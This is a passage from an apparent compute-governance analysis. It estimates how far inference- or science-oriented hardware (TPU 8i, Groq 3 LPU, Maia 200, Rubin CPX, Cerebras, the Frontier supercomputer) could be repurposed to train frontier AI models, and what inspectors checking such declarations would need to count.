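DeepSeek trains and serves its models on the same chips, so its hardware doesn't tie the fleet to either job. An operator's declaration that its fleet is for inference would seem more credible if it had bought chips designed for inference. In April 2026, Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs as two specialised chips, 8t for training and 8i for inference. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) write in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Google made two chips because pretraining, post-training and live serving had come to need different hardware.

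| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Large-scale pretraining | Sampling, serving and reasoning |
| Peak rate in 4-bit numbers (FP4) | 12.6 petaFLOP/s | 10.1 petaFLOP/s |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip | 19.2 Tb/s | 19.2 Tb/s |
| Largest pod (chips on one scale-up network) | 9,600 | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 are active |
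| Topology | 3D torus | Boardfly |
| Scale-out bandwidth per chip | 400 Gb/s | Not stated |

Most of these figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi. The scale-up figure for 8i is from *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the companion announcement by Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* gives both network speeds for 8t.

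Each chip is designed around the bottleneck in its main job. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* explains that arithmetic limits training, while memory speed limits generating answers one token at a time. 8i therefore has more and faster HBM than 8t, and three times as much on-chip memory, which can hold part of the cache for long conversations. It also splits its arithmetic between two cores. When batches are small, a core often has to wait for data from other chips, and the other core can work in the meantime. 8t does all its arithmetic in one core, which the large batches used in training keep busy.

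Little of this would hurt training. The extra HBM leaves more room for training state, and some inference chips have no HBM. The 8i's peak 4-bit performance is only 20% below the 8t's. The 8i also has a circuit called the Collectives Acceleration Engine, which quickly combines results from different cores. StorageReview expects it to make little difference to training, where delays in combining results are a small part of each step.

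A more serious loss is the SparseCores, small processors for irregular data movement that 8t has and 8i lacks. In a mixture-of-experts model, they help sort tokens by expert and send them to the right chips. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how Google's engineers moved one communication step onto the SparseCores of Ironwood, the previous TPU, and overlapped its stages. This raised serving throughput by 4 to 14% with long prompts and by 26% in a test with long answers. These are the best measurements available, but nobody has shown that training would gain or lose by the same amount.

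### The torus and Boardfly

In a 3D torus, the chips form a three-dimensional grid. Each chip links to six neighbours, two along each dimension, and the last chip in every row connects back to the first, so each row is a ring. Data for a distant chip passes through the chips in between, and each link it crosses is one hop. Gupta and Mugazambi work out the longest trip in a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16. Data never has to travel more than halfway round any ring, so the longest trip is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops.

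The long trips hardly matter when the chips sum gradients in an all-reduce, because each chip only needs to pass partial sums to the next chip in its ring. StorageReview describes a common arrangement that uses one dimension of the torus for data parallelism, another for tensor parallelism, and the third for pipeline parallelism.

Boardfly has fewer hops because it has more long-distance links. Four chips sit on a board, eight boards form a group of 32 chips, and up to 36 groups form a pod. Each board connects directly to every other board in its group. Each group also connects directly to every other group, through optical switches that steer light between fibres. The longest route is seven hops, which is consistent with up to three hops within the first group, one between groups, and up to three within the destination group.

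Gupta and Mugazambi say the design cuts latency by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. This matters most when serving a mixture-of-experts model, because the user has to wait each time a token is sent to its experts.

Training handles far more tokens at once, so total bandwidth matters more than the delay on each trip. Boardfly seems to have the advantage here too for expert traffic. Dividing the 1,024-chip torus in half across its long side cuts 128 links. Dividing 32 Boardfly groups into two sets of 16 cuts at least 256, one for each pair of groups on opposite sides. If the 19.2 Tb/s counts both directions and each chip splits it across six links, a link carries about 200 GB per second each way. The 133 GB of expert traffic per chip in the earlier example would then take about 1.3 seconds on the torus and 0.7 seconds on Boardfly.

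This comparison slightly understates 8t's performance, because its users could keep each copy's experts in a smaller block of the torus and use the SparseCores to manage the traffic. The torus is also better for gradient sums, but those are a much smaller load and would take well under a second on either network. Still, Google designed 8i's network around all-to-all traffic, which is the hardest kind for most training clusters to handle.

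### Why Google kept both chips flexible

Google presents 8i as a chip that can do more than serve models. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", though each is more efficient at the work it specialises in. Gupta and Mugazambi write that both support every stage of a model's life, and they recommend 8i for post-training as well as serving. Software is not a major obstacle either. Programs written for Ironwood in the usual frameworks also run on the new chips, and Google's compiler adapts them to Boardfly. Both chips support MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models.

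Vahdat explained the decision in *Google's AI Infrastructure Chief, Amin Vahdat, on the Physics & Economics of Frontier AI*, an episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast *Training Data*. According to 张's *谷歌AI基建主管谈*, a Chinese report on the interview, Google split the line because it expected inference to reach at least half of computing demand. At that share, the gains from specialised chips began to outweigh the loss of flexibility. Each chip can still do the other's work, but at lower performance. If the 8i had been unable to train at all, Google would have had to predict the demand for training and for inference over the chips' six-year life.

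Such a forecast would be very difficult. Vahdat also said in the interview that Google has to double the number of tokens it can serve about every six months, mostly through better software and models. Over six years, that would multiply its output by about 4,100. If each doubling took seven months instead, output would multiply by about 1,250. An owner who ordered inference-only chips for the faster growth and got the slower growth could be left with a lot of idle hardware, while flexible chips could be used for training.

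Other large buyers face the same uncertainty, so a chip sold for inference will probably still be able to train unless removing that ability makes it much cheaper or faster. Google's remarks do not include a figure for how much performance the 8i loses in training, so this has to be estimated.

### What one pod could train

A pod has enough memory to train the 2-trillion-parameter reference model. Its 1,024 active chips have about 295 TB of HBM between them, and the model's training state takes 32 TB. A pod could hold nine copies, with a little space left for activations. A more realistic plan would spread each copy over 256 chips, for four copies per pod. Each chip would hold 125 GB of training state and have 163 GB free.

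Calculating the speed is harder because Gupta and Mugazambi give 8i's peak rate only for 4-bit numbers, while training mostly uses 8-bit or 16-bit. On 8t, the 4-bit rate is double the 8-bit rate. On an older TPU, v5p, 16-bit training runs at half the 8-bit rate, according to The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor*. The table assumes both ratios hold for 8i. Like the earlier H100 estimates, it uses 90% goodput and utilisation of 40% in 16-bit and 35% in the smaller formats.

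| Number format | Assumed peak per chip | Chips for the reference run in 100 days | Pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | about 127,000 | 124 |
| 8-bit | 5 petaFLOP/s | about 73,000 | 71 |
| 4-bit | 10.1 petaFLOP/s | about 36,000 | 36 |

The 8-bit row may be based on too low a speed. Glitchwire's *Google splits TPU strategy with eighth gen chips* lists 11.6 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit for a pod of 1,152 chips. That comes to 10.1 petaFLOP/s per chip, the same as the 4-bit figure. Either the site mislabelled Google's number, or 8i is as fast in 8-bit as in 4-bit. If it is as fast, the reference run would need only 36,000 chips in 8-bit.

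On the 8-bit assumption, a single pod has a size gap of about 71 and would take more than 19 years to finish the reference run. It could complete a smaller run of 10^25 FLOP, Anthropic's suggested threshold for regulation, in about 71 days. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would take around 23 days at the same efficiency.

An operator the size of Google could well own 71 pods of 8i, but they might not all be at one site. Vahdat said in the Sequoia interview that training clusters tend to be single sites of about a gigawatt, while serving clusters are smaller and spread around the world to be near users. An inspector should therefore ask how many 8i pods share a site as well as how many the operator owns.

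### A range for the efficiency penalty

The efficiency penalty for training on 8i depends mainly on the network between pods, because the network inside each pod is fast. Gupta and Mugazambi do not state 8i's scale-out bandwidth or report a training run on the chip, so any estimate of the penalty has to be a range.

If each pod first adds up the gradients of its own copies, it then sends nearly twice the 4 TB total to the other pods, or about 7.8 GB per step for each of its 1,024 chips. The next table assumes that this traffic and the arithmetic do not overlap. It uses 400 Gb/s, the bandwidth of 8t, as the standard for a purpose-built cluster.

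| Scale-out link per chip | Time to send 7.8 GB | Penalty with 10 s of arithmetic per step | Penalty with 2 s of arithmetic per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 0.16 s | 1 | 1 |
| 25 Gb/s | 2.5 s | about 1.2 | about 2 |
| 4 Gb/s | 16 s | about 2.5 | about 8 |
| 1 Gb/s | 62 s | about 7 | about 30 |

With ten-second steps, the range is 1 to about 7. At 1 Gb/s, the same weak links would slow a fleet of 72-GPU racks about three times as much, because fewer chips share the work of sending each set of gradients.

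The penalty for Google's own 8i fleets is probably near the low end of the range. StorageReview writes that Virgo, the new scale-out network, serves both chips, although Gupta and Mugazambi describe it only in connection with 8t. If 8i uses Virgo at full speed, the penalty is about 1. If it has only Jupiter, Google's general data-centre network, the bandwidth could still be ample. StorageReview puts Jupiter's capacity at 13 petabits per second per building. Divided among 73,000 chips, that is nearly 180 Gb/s per chip, although other traffic would take some of it and the server ports might be slower. With ten-second steps, the penalty would reach 2 only if bandwidth fell to about 6 Gb/s per chip.

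Interruptions should also be less disruptive than in an ordinary inference fleet. A full pod has 128 more chips than it can use at once, which presumably serve as spares. According to 张, Google's optical switches can redirect connections from a failed TPU rack to a spare one within milliseconds. Vahdat's announcement gives a goodput target of more than 97% for 8t but none for 8i.

Training on 8i would take somewhat more chip-hours, relative to 8t, than the table suggests. The difference in peak rate alone means 1.25 times as many, if both chips slow down equally in larger number formats. If the lack of SparseCores added another 26%, the largest gain measured from them on Ironwood, the factor would be about 1.6. That would be a good reason for Google to pretrain on 8t when it has the choice, but a government racing to finish a model, or a company that had run out of 8t chips, could easily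 accept the extra chip-hours.

### Earlier TPUs that did both jobs

In November 2023, Google announced that it had run a single language-model training job on about 50,000 TPU v5e chips. The v5e was the low-cost chip of its generation, and Google sold it for both training and inference. Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* lists the chip's peak as 197 × 10^12 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a fifth of an H100's, and its figures imply that the chip has 16 GB of memory. Fifty thousand v5e chips had about the same combined peak as 10,000 H100s, which was more than that of the A100 cluster that trained GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model.

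The job was a demonstration of scaling and did not produce a frontier model, but it showed that thousands of small, cheap chips could work together on training. Each v5e pod had only 256 chips and about 4 TB of HBM, so the job had to span nearly 200 pods. A single pod could not have held one copy of the reference model. An 8i pod has about 70 times as much memory as a v5e pod, which makes it much easier to use for large models.

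Ironwood is a more recent precedent. Google launched it in 2025 as its first chip "for the age of inference". ServeTheHome's *Google Ironwood TPU Swings for Reasoning Model Leadership at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) called it the first TPU explicitly designed for large-scale inference instead of training. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, now describes it as engineered for large-scale training, reasoning and inference.

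Customers seem to agree with the newer description. Ibarra and colleagues write in their account of Ironwood that Anthropic has committed to more than a million TPUs, mainly for training. It is buying about 400,000 of them and renting the rest through Google's cloud. 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人* that Dylan Patel, the founder of Ibarra's research firm, SemiAnalysis, has said Anthropic does almost all of its pretraining on TPUs. Patel did not say which generation, so his remark does not prove that any particular Claude model was trained on Ironwood.

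A full Ironwood pod has 9,216 chips and a peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation and 90% goodput, it could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 86 days. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train. A pod's size gap for the reference run is about 9. An inspector who took the launch slogan as a description of Ironwood's capabilities would have overlooked a machine that could train a frontier model.

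However, Ironwood is limited evidence about 8i, because its SparseCores, torus and very large pods all suit training. According to TechPowerUp, Vahdat said Ironwood combined functions from previously separate designs, so Google apparently built it for both training and inference but advertised it only for inference. With 8i, Google made trade-offs that favor inference over training, including smaller pods and no SparseCores.

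### The 8i Max

*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced two more chips in this generation on 9 November 2026. Google Cloud's product page lists 8i Max as "coming soon", with twice the compute, on-chip memory and HBM bandwidth of 8i. If the doubling applies to the 4-bit rate, 8i Max will reach about 20 petaFLOP/s. That is 1.6 times the peak of 8t, which Google introduced for pretraining seven months before 8i Max. The reference run would then need about 36,000 8i Max chips in 8-bit arithmetic, half as many as with 8i.

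8i Max also fits twice as much silicon into the same rack space, so an inspector who counted racks without checking the chip model could underestimate a fleet's capacity by half. The network may also vary more. Vahdat writes that Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers and lets them install the chips in their own data centres. A customer who only wants to serve models might spend less on the links between pods, and the penalty there could be far higher than in Google's own buildings.

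## Groq's LPU, a chip whose design does rule out large-scale training

Google gave the TPU 8i the memory and links that training needs. Groq, a chip start-up, specialised its language processing unit (LPU) much further. The LPU has no HBM and keeps the model in SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor. SRAM takes up a lot of space, so each LPU holds less than a gigabyte. Nvidia sells the current version under a deal with Groq. It paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its team, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) in *Nvidia*.

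An operator who declares a hall of LPUs as an inference site has a stronger case than one with GPUs or TPUs. The LPU has so little memory that pretraining a frontier model on it in the ordinary way would take an enormous fleet, and Nvidia promotes the chip only for inference. But the small memory is less of a barrier if the chips can use a large memory elsewhere.

### Why the LPU is fast at inference

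Generating each token requires reading the model's weights, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed. The TPU 8i takes about 33 milliseconds to read all of its HBM, while Nvidia's current LPU, the Groq 3, reads its 500 MB of SRAM in about 3 microseconds. But each LPU holds so little that the weights of the 2-trillion-parameter reference model would fill 4,000 of them, compared with 25 H100s.

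The LPU also saves time by following a fixed schedule. Its compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the chip, decides in advance when every calculation and every transfer between chips will happen. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) reports that the chip has no branching, so the data cannot change which instructions it runs. Hundreds of chips can then work in step without unexpected waits.

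Training depends more on arithmetic, where the LPU is weak. Patel and colleagues put the Groq 3 at 1.2 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit numbers, about 60% of the peak of an H100, a chip from 2022.

### Fitting the training state into SRAM

Groq (2024) lists 230 MB of SRAM for the first LPU. Nvidia lists 128 GB for an LPX rack of 256 Groq 3 chips. The table applies these figures to the reference model and its 32 TB of training state. The last row assumes the same utilisation and goodput as the earlier GPU estimates, which favours the LPU.

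| | First LPU | Groq 3 LPU |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per chip | 230 MB | 500 MB |
| Peak rate | 0.19 petaFLOP/s (16-bit) | 1.2 petaFLOP/s (8-bit) |
| Chips to hold the weights for serving | about 8,700 | 4,000 |
| Chips to hold the training state | about 139,000 | 64,000 |
| Chips to do the reference run's arithmetic in 100 days | about 1.7 million | about 300,000 |

Four hundred H100s could hold the same training state, so a cluster of that size could start training the reference model, though it would take more than a century to finish. A Groq 3 fleet would need at least 250 racks to hold one copy in its SRAM. With the memory savings described earlier, which cut the training state to six bytes per parameter, it would need about 94.

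The shortage matters less for a very large fleet. The 300,000 Groq 3 chips needed for the arithmetic could hold four copies of the training state. But each copy would span 64,000 chips, and Patel and colleagues describe direct links that join only four racks, or 1,024 chips. Each copy would therefore have to run as a pipeline of about 63 such groups. If the operator fed each step's data through in 63 portions, the groups would be idle about half the time. Reducing that to a fifth of the time would take about 250 portions.

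Training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, because the backward pass uses them again. Inference can discard them once the next layer has used them. With 60 layers, a million tokens in progress and 20 KB per token per layer, saving only the input to each layer takes 1.2 TB, the memory of another 2,400 Groq 3 chips. The chips must then recompute the other activations during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. Saving all the activations would avoid that extra work but take many times more memory.

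### Number formats and the missing backward pass

Number formats are a smaller problem. The first LPU can multiply 16-bit numbers, which are precise enough for training. Nvidia quotes the Groq 3's speed for 8-bit numbers, the main format used to train DeepSeek-V3. However, a developer might need a workaround for imprecise sums, as DeepSeek did on the H800.

Software is a bigger obstacle. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *System Overview*, which introduces scientists at a US national laboratory to the first LPU, describes tools that compile a model and run it. Nvidia's long technical account of the Groq 3 likewise covers only inference and assigns training to the company's Rubin GPUs. To train on LPUs, a developer would need a compiler that also schedules the backward pass, reserves memory for activations and updates the weights, which stay constant during inference.

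The LPU's fixed schedule would not prevent training a dense model, because every training step performs the same operations in the same order. A mixture-of-experts model is harder to schedule because the data determine which experts receive each token. When serving such models, Nvidia uses GPUs for the less predictable parts and LPUs for the experts' calculations.

Nvidia describes the SRAM design as relatively unsuited to training but does not call training impossible, according to Kwon (2026) in the Korean news report *엔비디아, '삼성 생산' 추론칩 '그록3' 양산 돌입…네비우스 첫 고객*.

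### Cerebras trains with memory outside the chip

Small on-chip memory does not always rule out training, since Cerebras can train large models even though it relies on SRAM, as Groq does. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the weights of large models in a separate unit called MemoryX, which sends them to the wafer as needed. Cerebras says that MemoryX also performs the weight updates, so the optimizer's values never have to fit on the wafer.

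MemoryX configurations range from 4 TB for a model with 200 billion parameters to 2.4 petabytes for one with 120 trillion. Both equal 20 bytes per parameter, a little more than the 16 assumed here for training state. The reference model would need about 40 TB.

Sandia National Laboratories has tested the method on a trillion-parameter model. Cerebras supplied a 55 TB MemoryX unit made with ordinary DDR5 server memory, and the team trained the model on a single CS-3, a system built around one wafer, before scaling the job up to 16 systems. This was a demonstration, and training a frontier model to completion would take far more computing time. But it shows that a processor can train a model whose training state is much too big for its own memory.

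Peake writes in *AI Chip Architectures* that Cerebras systems now serve OpenAI's models. An inspector at such a site would learn little about training capacity from the wafers alone, and would need to know how much MemoryX the operator had. The operator could add more later, since the units are, according to Lockwood, standard x86 servers with memory and optional flash storage.

Nvidia's LPX rack has 12 TB of DDR5 outside the LPUs, so three racks could store the reference model's training state. But according to Patel and colleagues, each LPU reaches outside memory through a single 100 Gb/s link. This link carries 12.5 GB per second, about 1/700 of the bandwidth of the TPU 8i's HBM.

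Even so, the link may be fast enough. Three racks have 768 such links, which could bring in the whole 32 TB in 3.3 seconds. Sending the updated values back would take another 3.3 seconds, unless the links can run at full speed in both directions at once. If each step included 10 seconds of arithmetic, these transfers would make it take 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. This estimate optimistically assumes that the DDR5 can keep up with the links and that software exists to stream the weights efficiently. But it suggests that the lack of such software is at least as big an obstacle to training on LPX racks as the small SRAM.

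### Maia 200 and Rubin CPX

Microsoft's Maia 200 is much closer to a general GPU. The January 2026 launch announcement, *Maia 200*, describes it as an inference accelerator with 216 GB of HBM, so about 150 chips could hold the reference model's training state. Microsoft also planned to use the chip for reinforcement learning, not only for serving finished models.

Maia 200's main weakness is 16-bit arithmetic. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) explains that the chip's matrix unit handles only 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit numbers. A separate vector processor does 16-bit work at an eighth of the 4-bit speed. That is still about 1.27 petaFLOP/s, which is faster than an H100 and, by the figures in Signal65's *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (2026), nearly twice as fast as Amazon's Trainium3. In 8-bit arithmetic, Maia 200 exceeds 5 petaFLOP/s,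 about the same as the rate assumed for the TPU 8i.

Dighe and Levin say Microsoft designed the network for inference, which needs only moderate synchronisation, and avoided the cost of a training-class network. The network is still fast. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft's Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes tests in which it reached almost 1.3 TB per second when summing 16-bit values and 655 GB per second in all-to-all traffic. One scale-up network joins up to 6,144 chips. If the all-to-all rate held across all the chips that share a model, the 133 GB of expert traffic in the earlier example would take about 0.2 seconds.

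A full group of 6,144 Maia 200 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 120 days in 8-bit arithmetic, assuming the usual 35% utilisation and 90% goodput. The size gap for the reference run is about 12, so it would need about 12 such groups. Maia 200 has no dedicated scale-out network, so traffic between groups would depend on what other links the operator had installed. Each group could sum its own gradients first, leaving about 1.2 GB per chip to send to the others. Even at 1 Gb/s per chip, sending that would take only about 10 seconds. If each training step took ten seconds, this would roughly double the step time, an efficiency penalty of around 2.

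An operator could add faster links between groups later. The software gap also looks smaller than Groq's, because Microsoft's tools already support PyTorch, the usual framework for training, and let developers write their own low-level routines. Faster 16-bit arithmetic would require a new chip. Microsoft has announced a new chip, Maia 300, for production use in 2027. Peddie (2026) reports in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that it will have 288 GB of HBM and that up to 12,288 chips will share a network.

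Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in 2025 for processing prompts (prefill), would also have been better suited to training than the LPU. Prefill resembles the forward pass of training because both run many tokens through the same weights together. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists 128 GB of GDDR7, which is cheaper and slower than HBM, and a peak of 30 petaFLOP/s at 4-bit precision. About 250 of the chips could have held the training state, and the slower memory would have hurt training less than token generation.

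Nvidia no longer offers Rubin CPX. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the chip was missing from the roadmap, apparently replaced by Groq's LPUs. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* reports that Nvidia executive Ian Buck said the company had postponed the idea and might return to it with Feynman, a later generation of GPUs.

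| Product | Chips to hold 32 TB of training state | Main obstacle to pretraining | Could an owner fix it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPU | 64,000, using SRAM alone | Small memory and no training software | Software could be added; more SRAM needs new chips |
| Rubin CPX (withdrawn) | about 250 | No HBM | Only with new chips |
| Maia 200 | about 150 | Slow 16-bit arithmetic; no scale-out network | Links could be added; faster 16-bit needs new chips |
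| Cerebras CS-3 | Held in MemoryX | Depends on having enough MemoryX | Yes, by buying more units |

### How long each limit would last

A software update can remove a software limit from every installed chip at once, with no deliveries or construction for an inspector to notice. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia said it was adding LPU support to CUDA, its main programming platform. ServeTheHome's report on the announcement does not mention training, but familiar tools would probably make it easier for outsiders to write the missing training software.

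Hardware limits last for the life of a chip, but its successor may not have them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) reports that later LPUs will gain Nvidia's 4-bit format and NVLink. Patel and colleagues also describe plans to stack DRAM, a much denser memory than SRAM, directly on a future LPU. That would weaken the memory barrier more than the other two changes. An agreement that exempted "LPUs" by name could exempt future chips that train well, so exempting specific chip models would be safer.

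### How often the hardware backs the declaration

Chips like the LPU probably make up a very small share of the world's inference capacity. Patel and colleagues say Groq never brought its second-generation LPU to market, and Nvidia did not announce full production of LPX until 24 August 2026. Nebius was the first cloud company to adopt it, and Kwon reports that the size of its order is undisclosed. A thousand LPX racks would have about the same peak 8-bit performance as 160,000 H100s, roughly a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

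Most large fleets use GPUs, TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft's Maia chips may become a significant part of its fleet, but Peddie notes that the company has not said what share of its AI work will run on them. In any case, Maia's design does not rule out training.

A site with many LPX racks would probably have GPUs too. Patel and colleagues argue that LPUs alone are uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, so Nvidia pairs LPX with its 72-GPU Rubin racks, which handle the prompts and part of the work on each new token. Those GPUs can train models, so an inspector would have to count them separately.

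## Frontier at Oak Ridge, a science machine tested on very large models

An operator can also declare that a cluster is for scientific simulation. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a good test case because three research groups have tried training language models on it and published their measurements. Oak Ridge bought Frontier for simulations in 64-bit arithmetic, and it was the first machine for open science to exceed 10^18 64-bit operations per second.

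Frontier has about 9,500 nodes, each with four AMD MI250X GPUs. An MI250X consists of two dies, and software treats each die as a separate GPU with 64 GB of HBM and a 16-bit peak of 191.5 teraFLOP/s. The three studies therefore count each die as a GPU, and a test on 3,072 "GPUs" used 1,536 MI250X cards.

Links inside a Frontier node run at 200 GB per second between the two dies of a card, 100 between some pairs of cards and 50 between the others, according to *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (Xu, Shafi and colleagues, 2025). Four Slingshot ports connect the node to the rest of the machine at 100 GB per second in total. An Nvidia DGX-A100 server has up to 600 GB per second between its GPUs and 200 to other servers.

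A Frontier node has half the scale-out bandwidth of a DGX-A100, 100 GB per second compared with 200, but it also has half as many GPUs, four instead of eight. Each GPU therefore gets 25 GB per second in both. Slower chips need less data, so bandwidth relative to compute also matters. For every petaFLOP/s of 16-bit peak, Frontier has about 65 GB per second of scale-out bandwidth, compared with 80 for the DGX-A100 and 51 for an H100 with its own 400 Gb/s port. Frontier's main weakness is inside the node, where its links are much slower than NVLink.

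Memory is no obstacle. The whole machine has about 4.9 petabytes of HBM, enough for 150 copies of the reference model's training state.

### Ten steps of a trillion-parameter model

In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023) started with Megatron-DeepSpeed, a training framework for Nvidia GPUs. They converted its Nvidia-specific code and worked with AMD to get versions of the missing libraries. They then searched automatically for the best way to divide a 175-billion-parameter model, and many of the layouts they tried ran out of memory.

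The largest model, with a trillion parameters, used tensor parallelism across the eight dies of a node and a pipeline of 64 nodes, so one copy occupied 512 dies. The chips ran at 38.4% of their listed peak on the model with 22 billion parameters, 36.1% on the one with 175 billion and 32.0% on the one with a trillion.

Dash and colleagues also measured how training speed changed as they added copies of the trillion-parameter model. When they increased the batch in proportion, each die worked as fast on 3,072 dies as on 1,024. When they kept the batch at about 8,000 sequences of text, efficiency on 3,072 dies was 87%.

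The perfect result would be hard to repeat on the whole machine. Each copy of the model processed 1,600 sequences per step, which kept all 64 pipeline stages busy. Frontier has room for 148 copies, which together would process about 485 million tokens per step. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, and they warned that very large batches could make training diverge. If 148 copies shared 16 million tokens, each would get about 54 sequences, and the stages of a simple pipeline would be idle more than half the time.

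### Efficiency on nearly half the machine

A second group, Singh, Singhania and colleagues (2025), tested a much larger part of Frontier in *Democratizing AI*. Their framework, AxoNN, splits every matrix multiplication along three dimensions instead of using a pipeline. They ran it on up to 32,768 dies, or 43% of Frontier, and on Perlmutter, a supercomputer in Berkeley with Nvidia A100s. They used larger models as they added chips.

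| Dies (Frontier) or GPUs (Perlmutter) | Parameters | Frontier, share of listed peak | Perlmutter, share of listed peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| 1,024 | 10 billion | 39.3% | 61.9% |
| 2,048 | 20 billion | 37.0% | 55.2% |
| 4,096 | 40 billion | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 36.3% | not tested |
| 16,384 | 160 billion | 32.4% | not tested |
| 32,768 | 320 billion | 22.0% | not tested |

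Singh and colleagues attribute the sharp drop in the last row to communication. The test used a realistic batch of 16.8 million tokens, which left only about 500 tokens per die, so each die had little arithmetic to do between exchanges. A longer run with a larger model could use a larger batch and would probably see a smaller drop.

Perlmutter's higher percentages do not show that it has a better network. When Singh and colleagues timed single chips multiplying large matrices, with no network involved, an A100 reached 90% of its listed peak and an MI250X die only 65%. As a share of those achievable speeds, Frontier reached 57.9% at 4,096 chips, slightly more than Perlmutter's 53.9%.

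The listed-peak percentages also look higher than utilisation as defined here. Singh and colleagues saved memory by discarding activations and recomputing them in the backward pass, and their figures appear to count that repeated work. They project that 8,192 dies could train the 80-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens in 25.5 days. That takes about 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies 28% utilisation instead of 36%. The same correction would lower the 22% in the last row to about 16.5%. Dash and colleagues also recomputed activations and reported the rate at which the hardware worked, so their 32% may be about 24%. This correction is less certain because they say the hardware rate and the model's own rate agreed closely.

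Software made a large difference to all these results. With the 320-billion-parameter model, one kind of matrix multiplication ran at only 6% of peak until AxoNN switched to an equivalent form that was nearly eight times as fast, which cut the computing time from 30.1 seconds to 13.2. Even so, Singh and colleagues project that a 640-billion-parameter model would take 15 months to train on the same 2 trillion tokens using 8,192 dies, which implies only about 12% utilisation. Dash and colleagues achieved at least twice that utilisation with a larger model, though on fewer dies, so the hardware alone probably does not explain the low figure.

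### Fitting the model's data to the links

Xu and colleagues tried to make better use of Frontier's uneven links. They started with ZeRO-3, which divides the weights, gradients and optimizer values among all the dies and gathers each layer's weights just before use. This saves memory but sends a lot of data between nodes. An improved version, ZeRO++, compresses the data and avoids some of the transfers.

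Their own method keeps the heaviest traffic on the fastest links. The two dies of a card share one copy of the weights, the eight dies of a node share the gradients, and the method spreads only the optimizer values across all the dies in the job. It also compresses weights to 8 bits and gradients to 4 bits before sending them. On 384 dies, it trained a 20-billion-parameter model 1.71 times as fast as ZeRO++ and 2.4 times as fast as ZeRO-3.

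The method needs a lot of memory because each die has to hold half of the model's weights. That limits it to models of about 36 billion parameters, while the reference model has 2 trillion. An operator could combine it with other ways of dividing the work to train a larger model, but the gain might not be as large.

All three studies measured speed in short tests. Dash and colleagues ran the trillion-parameter model for ten steps. Singh and colleagues ran ten steps per configuration and averaged the last eight. To check that compression did not harm learning, Xu and colleagues tracked training for up to 14 billion tokens, about a thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's training data.

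Short tests hardly measure goodput and can miss instability that develops later. Singh and colleagues had to abandon Megatron-LM's model code on Frontier because training with it was unstable. They did train Meta's finished Llama 3.1 405B for another 100 steps on 128 dies. This shows that Frontier can update a very large model, but it provides little evidence of how the machine would perform over months of operation. The Swiss supercomputer Alps provides better evidence on that.

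### Frontier's size gap

Frontier has about 37,900 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 383 teraFLOP/s. At 32% utilisation and with no interruptions, they would deliver about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. At that rate, the reference run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly seven years. The table also applies the 90% goodput assumed for other machines and shows how much the answer depends on utilisation.

| Utilisation | Basis | FLOP in 100 days | Size gap | Time for the reference run |
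|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | Dash and colleagues, as reported | 3.6 × 10^25 | 28 | 7.6 years |
| 24% | The same, without recomputation | 2.7 × 10^25 | 37 | 10 years |
| 16.5% | Singh and colleagues on 32,768 dies, without recomputation | 1.9 × 10^25 | 54 | 15 years |

No developer would start a run that long, but very little of the gap comes from Frontier being designed for science. At 40% utilisation, the reference run needs about 325,000 H100s for 100 days. Comparing Frontier with that cluster shows how much each cause contributes to the gap.

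| Cause | Contribution to the size gap |
|---|---|
| Fewer chips (37,900 instead of 325,000) | 8.6 times |
| Slower chips (383 teraFLOP/s instead of 989) | 2.6 times |
| Lower utilisation (16.5 to 32% instead of 40%) | 1.25 to 2.4 times |
| All three multiplied | 28 to 54 times |

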